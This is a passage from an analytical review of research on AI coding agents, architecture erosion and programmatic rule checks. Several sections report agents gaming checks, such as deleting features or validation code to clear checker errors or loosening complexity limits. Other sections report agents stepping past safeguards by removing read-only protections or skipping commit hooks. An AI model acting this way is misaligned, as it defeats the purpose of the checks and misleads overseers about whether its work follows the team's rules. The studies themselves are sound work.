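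On 121 tasks with three models, agents given the collected rules had 7% to 11% higher compliance than agents without them. The gain was 32% to 45% for contribution requirements such as the list of changes, and smaller for rules about behavior. The agents with the rules also completed 6 to 9 percentage points more tasks correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the extra rules did harm. In a sample of RepoNorm's collected rules, 86% were correct, so a person should still read the rules before an agent relies on them.

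### Which models these results describe

All three of the main benchmarks used models older than the ones Xu and Wu tested in October:

| Benchmark | Models |
|---|---|
| SWE-Shield (April 2026) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 |
| Constraint Decay (May 2026) | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen3-235B, Devstral-Small |
| SWE-Gate (September 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o-mini |

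Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these three benchmarks on models from autumn 2026. The failures in Constraint Decay are the most likely to have become less common, since most were ordinary programming errors, such as faulty queries, which models make less often as they get better at programming. It is harder to predict whether newer models also respect constraints that no test covers. GPT-5.5 complied more often than the weaker models in SWE-Gate, but Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which more capable models tended to write more bloated code with more dependencies between its parts, even with detailed prompts. The benchmarks also score one change at a time, so they don't measure damage that builds up over many changes.

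## Architecture erosion over many changes

One misplaced query does the bookshop little harm. The trouble starts when later changes build on it. Here an agent handles four requests in separate sessions, beginning with the stock count:

| Request | What the agent does | Why it looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show how many copies are in stock | Writes the query in `server/book_page` | The query sits next to the code that uses it |
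| 2. Warn customers who want more copies than the shop has | Imports the count function from `server/book_page` into `server/basket` | It reuses existing code |
| 3. Leave out copies in other customers' baskets | Makes the count function ask `server/basket` for the reserved copies | One edit corrects both the page and the warning |
| 4. Give staff a list of books that are running low | Writes a second query in `server/staff_list` | Staff want reserved copies included, and another server file already queries the database |

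All tests pass after every request, and only the changes for the first and fourth break a written rule. But after the third, the book page and the basket import each other, so a programmer can no longer test or move one without the other. After the fourth, two separate queries count copies. When the shop opens a second warehouse, somebody has to find both, and an agent asked to correct the count on the book page has no reason to open the staff list. If the first query had gone into the database folder, the later changes could have called it there, which would have avoided the circular import.

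The fourth request also shows how erosion can lead to more erosion, because the agent copied a shortcut from an earlier session. Thoughtworks' *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), a short note from a software consultancy, warns that such drift compounds as agents and people copy existing patterns, including bad ones.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

The third request made the book page depend on the basket. That is an architectural decision, although the programmer only asked for a more accurate number. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, argue that agents now make such decisions all the time and that almost nobody reviews them as decisions. From a survey of six tools, they identify five ways this happens:

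- The choice of model matters, because different models structure code differently.
- An agent that splits a task among sub-agents also tends to set the boundaries between modules.
- Where a team has set no rules, the agent falls back on habits from its training data.
- Templates and whole-project generation settle the framework, database, login system and hosting in one go.
- The tool determines how the finished program connects to outside services.

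Human programmers also make undocumented decisions, but Konrad and colleagues see agents' decisions as different in scale, speed and opacity. Asked for a to-do app with user accounts, an agent chooses a database and a login system within seconds and leaves no record of why. In Perry and Wolf's terms, the program has elements and form but no rationale. The paper recommends treating prompts as architectural documents and starting a review when an agent's change makes the code grow past a set limit.

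As an illustration, the researchers had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts:

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Parts that the simplest version lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of common questions | 141 | 2 | |
| Return answers in a fixed, checked format | 472 | 4 | Format checker, retries, fallback answers |
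| Search a knowledge base, look up accounts, hand over to a person | 827 | 6 | Tool registry, loop for running tools, SQLite database |

Konrad and colleagues call this the same task in different words, but the third prompt asks for a program that does more, so a larger program is to be expected. The SQLite database is more interesting because the prompt, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't ask for one. The researchers ran each prompt only once and don't offer the result as proof. They argue convincingly that agents make architectural decisions without anyone noticing, but not that those decisions are bad. Testing that would require following a program through several changes.

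### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier code. Each problem is a series of checkpoints. At the first, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

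In one problem, the program first searches Python files for text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on a language's grammar, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific code throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

The benchmark's measure of "structural erosion" starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. This is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches, for example at an `if`. The researchers combine it with the function's length:

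```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10
          ----------------------------------------------
          mass of all functions
```

For the bookshop's stock code, the calculation might look like this:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the page | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Check the basket | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
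| Count available copies | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |

Only the last function is above the threshold, so erosion is 60 / 100 = 0.6. If its complexity were 10, erosion would be 0. In a small program, two extra `if` statements can therefore change the score a lot.

The measure also doesn't account for imports, so the score would stay at 0.6 if the count function were moved into the wrong folder. It shows whether complexity is building up in a few functions. That is a different problem from a breach of the intended architecture, although an agent that keeps adding to whatever code it finds can cause both.

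The March 2026 version of *SlopCodeBench* tested 11 models on 20 problems with 93 checkpoints in total. A trajectory is one agent's run through one problem. Erosion rose in 80% of trajectories, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 89.8%. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 17.2% of the checkpoints.

The enlarged version from May has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the checkpoints. Opus 4.6 passed only 9.7%, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The low scores partly reflect strict grading. A checkpoint counts only if all its tests and all earlier tests pass, so one early mistake can make the model fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the requirements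 explicitly mention or show, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

From the first checkpoint to the last, the average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth is natural because the program has more to do, but some is plainly avoidable. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Seven command-line options each had their own pair of nearly identical branches, where a single shared function would have been enough.

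### Human code and better prompts

To see whether any growing program would show the same pattern, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits from each project's history:

| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

If erosion went up and down at random, it would rise in about half of all cases, so the 77% is clear evidence of a trend, but the 53% hardly is. The paper also reports that agents' erosion grows five times as fast per step, but that comparison is weak because the steps differ. An agent's step is a whole new feature, while a step in the open-source projects is the gap between two sampled commits, which could be a day or a year.

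The researchers then tried two other prompts on three models. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The list had the larger effect on erosion:

| Model | Average erosion, plain prompt | With the list | Checkpoints passed, plain prompt | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
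| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With better prompts, the code started out better but generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, as in the March version. The one exception was GPT-5.4 with the list, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

The paper concludes that prompting does little to slow the decline. This somewhat understates the list's value, because two of the three models averaged less erosion with the list than the open-source projects did, and a team may care more about how complicated its code is than about how fast that complexity is changing. The drop in GPT-5.5's success rate is a more serious drawback.

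The newest scores are on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, published by a company that supports the benchmark. It lists 34 runs, including these:

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
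| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The newer models mostly write less redundant code than GPT-5.5, but their erosion is no lower overall. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, seems to matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both had much less erosion at the highest setting than at the medium one. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether the newest models' code still declines from one checkpoint to the next. The leaderboard doesn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

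### Sequences of changes in existing projects

Most professional programmers work on existing code, so *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-STEP, a benchmark built from the history of six popular Python projects. It has 963 pull requests in 168 chains, each 3 to 11 pull requests long. The main experiment used 15 chains with 80 pull requests in total. In one condition, the agent started each pull request from the developers' own code. In another, it worked through each chain in order, building on its own earlier changes.

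Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66.3% of the requests in isolation but only 43.8% in sequence. GPT-5.2 fell less, from 56.3% to 48.8%. Giving the agent all the requirements in a single document worked no better overall than giving them in sequence.

The failures suggest that this has a cause other than the agents' own bad code. Gemini 3 Pro sorted Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures in the sequential condition and attributed 20 to the agent working on an earlier request. In one case, the agent had to fix a pandas function that turns nested data into a table, but it saw test results from a previous request and built that request's feature again. The agent carried the whole conversation from one request to the next, so a fresh session for each request might have prevented many of these mistakes.

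The agents' code became more complicated than the developers' in the three projects the researchers examined. In Haystack, a library for building AI applications, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven requests, but SonarQube, a program that scans code for quality problems, estimated that the work needed to clean up the model's code rose sharply. The estimate for the developers' version stayed near zero. These comparisons cover at most six chains, so they are only suggestive.

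A more direct test of whether agents' code is harder to build on comes from Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* The experiment had two main steps after some preparation:

1. The researchers took a benchmark task and emptied the functions that it concerned, keeping their names and inputs.
2. An agent filled the functions in again. The researchers kept only versions that passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the benchmark task.
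3. The same model then attempted the benchmark task twice, once on the agent's version and once on the developers' original.

With four models and four benchmarks, this gave 16 comparisons. The later task succeeded less often on agent-written code in 12 of them, by 1.0 to 13.1 percentage points. It succeeded more often in three, and one was a tie. Some of the gaps rest on very few tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point loss on one benchmark, for example, is two tasks out of 16. Across the 406 tasks that all four models shared, the average loss was about 5.5 points. In the 454 cases where the later task succeeded on only one of the two versions, that version was the human-written one 64.3% of the time, a split that is unlikely to arise by chance.

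Standard measures of the first version's length and complexity did not predict which attempts would fail. A difference between the agent's and the developers' code in how it handled errors or bad input was a better predictor. For instance, the developers' function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's substitutes an empty value and continues, though both pass the existing tests. When the versions differed in this way, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

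This is also a reason for caution about SlopCodeBench, whose erosion score uses two of the same measures, complexity and length. High erosion may not mean that the next change will fail. Patel and colleagues' result is also weakened because the project's developers wrote the final tests for their own code, and a test may expect the exact error that this code raises. The experiment also can't show whether agents put code in the right place, because the agents only filled in functions that the developers had already placed.

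### Real projects before and after adoption

None of these experiments included a team that reads the code and tidies it up. Studies of real projects do, but they make the effect of the agents harder to isolate. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 projects before and after January 2024 and found that 59% had more erosion afterwards. AI tools spread in that period, but the projects also got older and larger.

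A difference-in-differences design deals with this by using similar projects that did not adopt agents. Their development shows what would probably have happened anyway. With invented numbers:

```
projects that adopted an agent:   100 → 110 problems   (+10)
similar projects that did not:    100 → 108 problems   (+8)

estimated effect of adoption:     10 - 8 = 2 problems
```

He, Miller and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* to study 806 projects that adopted Cursor. Larsen and Moghaddam report that adoption raised the number of static-analysis warnings (problems flagged by programs such as SonarQube) by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and that lines of code grew by 28.6%. By these figures, warnings per line hardly rose, but complexity grew faster than the code did.

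Larsen and Moghaddam used the design to study architecture, comparing 74 Java projects that showed traces of agent use with 77 similar ones that did not. For most projects, they had monthly snapshots from six months before adoption to six months after. They used a program named Arcan to search each snapshot for four architectural smells, which are dependency patterns that often make a system harder to change. Java groups related code into packages, which are much like the bookshop's folders.

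| Smell | What it is | How it could look in the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Parts depend on each other in a circle | The book page and the basket after the third request |
| Unstable dependency | A package depends on one that is less stable than itself | The database folder imports something from the book page |
| Hub-like dependency | A component uses many others and many others use it | One file of helper functions connects to every page |
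| God component | A package is too large and has too many jobs | The server folder also handles payments, newsletters and printing |

A package is stable here if many others import it and it imports few. If a stable package depends on a less stable one, changes to the less stable package can spread to everything that relies on the stable one.

The projects adopted agents in different months, so the researchers used the non-adopters and the months before adoption to predict how each adopter would have developed without an agent. They then compared the prediction with what happened. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. The groups showed no sign of diverging in the six months before adoption, which supports that assumption. However, a team might start using an agent just as it begins a major modernization, and the estimated effect of the agent would then include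 the effect of the modernization.

After adoption, the code grew by 12.8% relative to the prediction. The number of smells rose by 1.1%, which is not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so a moderate increase is still possible. If the new code had contained smells at the same rate as the old code, the count would have risen by about 13%, just outside that interval.

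Cyclic dependencies make up most of the total. An average project had 333 of them and fewer than ten of each other type of smell. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but that increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing four smells.

### Why the falling density was not an improvement

Larsen and Moghaddam's main measure was smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines of code. It fell by 6.7%, which could easily pass for good news. A project with 300 smells in 100,000 lines shows why it isn't:

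```
before:  300 smells / 100.0 thousand lines = 3.00
after:   303 smells / 112.8 thousand lines = 2.69
```

The project has three more tangles than before. Their density fell only because the codebase grew. Larsen and Moghaddam point this out and warn that any measure per line of code can mislead when a tool makes people produce more code.

The density in this example falls by about 10%. The published figure of 6.7% is smaller because the researchers estimated the effect on the logarithm of density plus one. Adding one lets them keep snapshots without smells, since zero has no logarithm, but it also shrinks the percentage. In the example, 3.00 and 2.69 become 4.00 and 3.69, a fall of 7.8%. When the researchers excluded the snapshots without smells and didn't add one, they estimated a fall of 13.0%.

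### How both results can be true

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. SlopCodeBench and He, Miller and colleagues looked mainly at code inside functions and files, whereas Larsen and Moghaddam looked at dependencies between classes and packages. The main function Opus 4.7 wrote could grow to 240 lines without adding an import. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them, though they did not test this. They cite earlier research in which about a third of static-analysis warnings never occurred alongside an architectural smell.

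Neither kind of measure compares the code with what the team intended. Arcan would find the circular dependency from the bookshop's third request, but not the misplaced query from the first, because a server file that imports a database library is not a smell. Ghimire and Damian checked written dependency rules in real commits, but found too few violations to tell whether agents break the rules more often.

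Human review could explain another part of the difference. In the benchmarks, nobody reads the code between requests, whereas a maintainer of a real project can refuse to merge the code for the third request or move the queries afterwards. In SWE-STEP, the developers' own code often became simpler over a chain of changes, perhaps because they cleaned up as they went. The review explanation is plausible but untested, because Larsen and Moghaddam did not measure how much review the projects did. They also don't know how much of the code the agents wrote, and they count a project that used an agent for a tenth of its changes as an adopter just like one that used it for everything.

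The projects in the two kinds of study also differed greatly at the start. Larsen and Moghaddam's averaged about 45,000 lines and had at least six months of history before the agent arrived, so it already had a structure to follow. Six months may be too short for new habits to show in a codebase of that size. The fall in density was still growing at the end of the period, and the researchers recommend looking again after a year or more. Arcan also ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, so the sample excludes them.

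An agent in SlopCodeBench starts from scratch and builds only on its own earlier decisions. Projects that use agents from the first day are closer to that situation, but Larsen and Moghaddam's criteria excluded them. Such projects are no longer unusual, since most of the newest projects Robbes and colleagues counted showed traces of agents.

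## Rules enforced by programs instead of instructions

An import checker would have caught the bookshop's first misplaced query before three later changes built on it. It also produces the same result for the same code every time it runs.

### From an import statement to an error message

Suppose an agent has just put the stock query in `server/book_page` and imported `pg`, a common library for PostgreSQL databases. An import checker works in five steps:

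1. It reads every source file and lists the import statements, with the file and line of each.
2. It builds a dependency graph. Each file or library is a point, and each import is an arrow from the file that contains it to whatever it imports.
3. It compares each arrow with the team's rules.
4. It prints an error for each forbidden arrow and exits with a failure code.
5. The harness passes the error back to the agent, or the continuous integration service blocks the merge.

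In the bookshop, the third step might give this:

| Import statement | Arrow leads to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `server/book_page`, line 3 | `database/books` | Allowed |
| `server/book_page`, line 4 | `pg` | Forbidden |
| `database/books`, line 1 | `pg` | Allowed |

In dependency-cruiser, a free checker for JavaScript and TypeScript, the database rule would look roughly like this:

```
{
  name: "only-database-uses-pg",
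  severity: "error",
  from: { pathNot: "^database/" },
  to:   { path: "node_modules/pg/" }
}
```

The rule forbids every arrow from a file outside the database folder to `pg`. The error message could then read:

```
ERROR only-database-uses-pg: server/book_page, line 4
Only database/ may import pg. Put the query in a function
in database/ and call that function from here.
```

A message that only named the forbidden import would leave the agent to guess at the repair.

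A checker can also follow the arrows in the graph to find problems that can't be seen in any single line of code. Suppose the client imports a file of shared helpers, and that file imports the server's discount function. The checker finds the path from client to server, even though nothing in the client folder mentions the server. It can find circular imports in the same way, such as the one between the book page and the basket.

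If the code already breaks the rule, the checker's first run reports every old import that breaks it. Ghimire and Damian therefore want such tools to support known exceptions. If the bookshop's checker had forty old server files on its list of exceptions, it would fail only when another file broke the rule.

### Where a check can sit

The same rule can take effect at different moments:

| Where | What happens in the bookshop |
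|---|---|
| Before a tool call | The harness inspects the edit and refuses to save a server file that imports `pg` |
| During the session | The agent runs the checker after its edits and reads the errors |
| At commit | A hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a set point, refuses the commit |
| In continuous integration | The service runs the checker on the pull request and blocks the merge |
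| As a permission | The server has no access to `pg`, so code that imports it can't run |

Early checks make mistakes easier to repair, because the agent hasn't yet built anything on them. But a check before every edit can block legitimate work, since moving code between folders may break a rule until the move is complete. Late checks are harder to avoid. An agent with a command line can skip a commit hook by adding one option to the command, but the continuous integration service usually runs on a machine the agent doesn't control. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Thoughtworks engineer Birgitta Böckeler recommends running fast checks during the session and repeating them after integration, along with slower checks.

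A permission prevents violations, so they don't have to be detected. The bookshop could turn each folder into a separate package and install `pg` only for the database package. This works only if the agent can't change the permission. In Lim and Neo's audits, when a task required changing a read-only file, agents usually removed the file's protection.

The rules can also help before the agent writes any code. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week project in which agents kept breaking rules, failing a check and then repairing their work. They eventually succeeded but wasted time, so the engineer built a program that looks up which rules apply to the files a task will probably change and adds only those to the agent's instructions.

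### Turning a context file into checks

Many teams have already written their rules in a context file. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a program that turns such a file into checks. It sorts the rules into four groups, which Sharma illustrates with the context file of Microsoft's editor VS Code:

| Rule, shortened | How ContextCov checks it | Result of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Never run `npm run compile` | A wrapper around `npm` inspects each command before it runs | The command doesn't run |
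| Put parentheses around a function's parameter only when necessary | A search through the parsed code | An error with the file and line |
| Code in `workbench/` belongs in one of four subfolders | A search through file paths and the import graph | An error with the file |
| Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model reads the change | A warning |

The last rule needs a language model because the import graph doesn't show which component a storage key belongs to. The model's verdicts are less certain, so they never block anything.

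To create the checks, ContextCov first splits the context file into single instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A language model rewrites each instruction to make sense on its own and assigns it to a group. A coding agent then writes the check, which developers can read and edit before using it. Checks for the first three groups then run without a language model.

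Sharma tried this on 12 Python projects. They were too old to have context files, so a language model wrote the files from the projects' contributor guides and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks, which reported 5,435 violations in the existing code. People examined 384 of these and judged 82.8% to be real. Some of the false alarms come from Sharma's deliberate preference for strict readings. For example, the check for "Use pnpm" blocks three competing tools everywhere, even if the team meant only one folder.

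An agent running GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks in three setups. In two of them, it could revise its work in up to five rounds of feedback:

| Setup | Patches without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Context file and comments from a second language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Context file and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

With ContextCov, no architectural violations remained at the end. But the same checks that gave the agent feedback also graded its final patches, so the 88.3% shows that agents can act on precise error messages and is weaker evidence that the patches followed the rules as a maintainer would understand them. When the second language model judged the final patches, it found no problems in 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the context file alone.

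Another reason to doubt the 50.3% is that Sharma reports identical results for that setup, 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations, whether ContextCov's checks or the language model did the grading. Two such different graders are unlikely to agree exactly, so one grader's results may have been reported for both by mistake. The rise in solved tasks is also uncertain, because the agent with only a context file got no extra rounds, and the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons Sharma made.

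Programs and language models seem to find different problems when they check code. Canedo estimates that his import checks covered about 80% of the task manager's architecture. A language model caught some of the violations outside that coverage but missed some that the import checks found. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21, so a good score from one was a weak predictor of a good score from the other.

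A program can also test whether required connections exist. *CodeSpec* (2026) generates checks for each part of a planned feature. These test whether the necessary functions exist, connect as planned and pass data from one to the next. For the stock count, such a check would fail if the book page never called the new function in the database folder. Canedo cites a pass rate of 71.8% on complex tasks with these executable specifications, compared with 43.8% with written ones.

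### Repairing the code or deleting it

An agent can make an error message go away by deleting the new feature instead of fixing the defect. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 30 pull requests from ten open-source projects. Wynter's team planted 31 defects, such as forbidden imports between layers, in 25 of the pull requests and left the other five correct.

In each setup, Claude Code worked on each pull request five times with each of three models. In one setup, it worked alone and had to review the change and fix any problems. In the others, it had to fix violations reported by CodeAssure, a commercial checker that gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. CodeAssure can also report when the agent has deleted a file that the pull request added, and Wynter tested it with and without this check.

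A run counted as a repair only if every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there:

| | Haiku 4.5 (small) | Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | Fable 5.1 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repaired** | | | |
| Agent alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| With findings | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| With findings and deletion check | 69% | 90% | 93% |
| **Feature removed** | | | |
| Agent alone | 10% | 25% | 35% |
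| With findings | 15% | 23% | 14% |
| With findings and deletion check | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The findings alone did little to stop Haiku and Sonnet from deleting code. The deletion check nearly eliminated deletion for the two larger models, and most cases that had ended in deletion now ended in repair, but each change cost 13 to 42% more. Fable's rise from 85% to 93% could still be chance, partly because some of its rewritten code did not compile. The agents had no compiler in this experiment.

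On its own, the largest model did no better than the medium one and removed the feature most often. Fable's success rate would have been 80% if the check had tested only whether the defect was gone.

When working alone, the agents also changed code that had nothing wrong with it. On the five correct pull requests, Haiku edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Fable edited it in 80% and deleted the feature in the other 20%. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing to fix, no agent edited any code. Part of that difference comes from the instructions, since agents working alone had to look for problems and agents with CodeAssure had to fix the ones it reported.

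The gains from the findings are large, but they don't measure how much better a check is than a written rule, because an agent working alone mostly had to guess the rules from the code. Only four of the ten projects had context files, and these covered just some of the planted defects. On pull requests that broke an architectural rule, Fable alone repaired the violation in 13 of 45 runs, compared with 45 of 45 when it had the findings and the deletion check (before the test of whether the code compiled). Much of that gain may come from learning what the rule was. A fairer comparison would give both agents the written rule and only one of them the checker.

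The other tools ran without project-specific rules, which also explains why they did poorly. Nine free analysis tools together found 8 of the 31 defects, and comments from GitHub Copilot's code review did not significantly raise the repair rate. Wynter's team, by contrast, had configured CodeAssure with the rules that the defects broke. The Rust compiler and its linter caught the most defects of the free tools, partly because three forbidden imports created a circular dependency between packages, which Rust does not allow.

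Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure. The outcome of every run is public, but anyone who wants to see the agents' code changes has to sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Enforced layers in practice

The best-known account of a whole product built this way is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). It describes an internal product that a team of three engineers, later seven, built in five months without writing any code by hand. The agent Codex wrote roughly a million lines, including the tests and the tools for checking the code.

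Each business area in the product has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Shared services such as login enter through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests enforce these rules, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the violation. The team began with one large AGENTS.md file, which took up context the agent needed for the task and went out of date. The file now has about 100 lines and mostly points to other documents. When a written rule doesn't work, the team writes a program to enforce it.

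The linters alone did not keep the code tidy. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including poor ones, and at first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They now have agents regularly scan the code for departures from written principles and propose small repairs. The team also has few checks that block a merge, because it thinks delays do more harm than mistakes that are easy to correct. This policy may suit an internal product better than a payment system.

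OpenAI sells Codex and benefits if companies believe that agents can maintain large programs. Lopopolo gives no count of violations and no comparison with a similar project that lacked the linters, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how such a codebase will hold up over years. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) points to OpenAI's "vested interest" and notes that the account doesn't explain how the team verified that the product behaved correctly. She also doubts that the method transfers easily to old codebases, where a new checker may produce more alerts than the team can handle.

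Böckeler then tried such checks on a dashboard that she had agents rebuild from scratch. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), she reports that the folders had become disorderly by about halfway through. She and the agent agreed on layers and wrote dependency-cruiser rules for them. Afterwards, the agent broke the rules a handful of times and used the error message to correct itself each time. It also created folders that no rule covered, so she added a rule that every new file must belong to the planned structure.

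She discusses failures more openly than OpenAI does, but her account covers one small application and, like OpenAI's, includes no comparison. Thoughtworks is a consultancy, so it also gains from interest in these methods.

### What the import graph leaves out

Import checkers miss dependencies that involve no import statement. One part of a program can call another over the network, or two parts can read and write the same stored data. Some languages also let a program load a file whose name it computes while running. In the bookshop, a server file could start the database's command-line program and send it a query without importing `pg`.

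A checker that misses errors can make an agent's work worse. One of Wynter's pull requests left four function calls broken, and CodeAssure reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call. Without CodeAssure, it had repaired all four every time. Wynter's company has since corrected the checker, and Wynter suggests telling agents to look for related problems that the checker didn't report.

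Rules about responsibility are harder still for a program to enforce. Suppose the bookshop's file for drawing the book page also contains the code that determines which customers get a staff discount. Every import may be allowed, but a programmer changing the discount policy would look elsewhere. Böckeler's dependency rules missed a real case in her dashboard. A file that was only supposed to connect the program's parts also contained login code, which supplied made-up data to users who weren't logged in.

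A language model with detailed instructions for reviewing the design did find the login code, as well as three nearly identical files. It also explained why one change to the date selection had touched more than 40 files. When Böckeler ran the review again, the model found a problem it had missed the first time. Such a review is useful, but a clean result is less reliable than a passing import check.

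### Satisfying the letter of a check

An agent can also obey a checker while defeating the rule's purpose. In two of Wynter's Python pull requests, a file that defined valid data imported code from a layer it was not allowed to use. In 21 runs across the different setups, the agent removed the import by deleting the validation that needed it, so the program no longer checked the data. The deletion check did not detect this because the file still existed and still contained code.

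Something similar could happen in the bookshop without any deletion. An agent adds this function to the database folder:

```
function run(query) { return pg.query(query) }
```

Any server file can now contain its own queries and pass them to `run`. The checker reports no violation because only the database folder imports `pg`, but the queries are spread across the server again. To prevent this, the team needs another rule limiting what the database folder can export, or a reviewer who notices the function.

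Agents may also change the check. Böckeler let her agent raise the limits on length and complexity slightly when it made no sense to rewrite the code. The agent often raised the complexity limit, though it suggested good simplifications when she pressed it. The complexity limit was the only one whose error message didn't include advice on how to respond. She found the list of exceptions a good place to start her own review.

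A team can be stricter with dependency rules. Wynter made the rule files read-only for the agent. A team can also require a person to approve any pull request that changes the checker's settings, which can have much the same effect.

### The cost of upkeep

Agents have made checks much easier to write. Böckeler says she would not have got her dependency rules in place quickly without an agent, because the configuration format is hard to learn. Somebody still has to maintain the checks, though, and they can become large, as they did in the project that Davis and colleagues describe.

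In that project, a software engineering professor used Claude to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. He inspected almost none of the code. At first he had agents audit the architecture, but the audits were expensive and gave inconsistent results, and the codebase soon became too large for one agent to examine. He then wrote a catalog describing each component, including its folders and boundaries, and gradually replaced the audits with ordinary programs.

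After 12 weeks, the project had this much code and supporting material:

| | Lines |
|---|---|
| The product itself | 420,000 |
| Tests and other checks that run the program | 405,000 |
| Documentation for agents | 247,000 |
| Static checks, including 577 written for this project | 238,000 |
| Other tools | 162,000 |
| Software for running the agents | 110,000 |

The supporting material was 2.75 times the size of the product. Tests made up about a third of it, and many ordinary projects have large test suites, but the static checks alone were more than half the size of the product. The professor co-wrote the paper and judged his own project, with nothing to compare it to. Davis and colleagues conclude that people still have to decide which failures deserve a new rule, even if agents write the check.

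Adding checks can also create conflicts between them. Böckeler's limits on the length of files and functions made the agent split its code into smaller pieces, which then had to pass long lists of values to one another. When a check never reports anything, a team can't easily tell whether the code is good or the check is broken. For a dependency rule, the team could test the check by deliberately adding a forbidden import now and then.

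The effort can still be worthwhile. Ghimire and Damian cite an earlier study in which a check in continuous integration found violations and developers fixed them before each release. They found that projects often left rules in context files broken, which is a much worse record.

### A large change that nobody reviewed

Some developers want to go further and replace human code review altogether. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports such an attempt with AICode, an agent that runs inside the editor VS Code. The agent had to change its own codebase of about 718,000 lines, much of which relied on a panel staying open while an AI request was running. The change had to let users close and reopen the panel without losing any output.

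The process had three main stages:

1. The agent wrote a specification and compared it with the code in 14 rounds, making about 85 corrections.
2. It wrote the code in three steps, then fixed the errors reported by the compiler and the tests.
3. It compared the code with the finished specification in 17 rounds, making 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two rounds in a row had found nothing.

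The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. Nobody read the code, and nobody ran the program until the end. It then worked as specified, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions.

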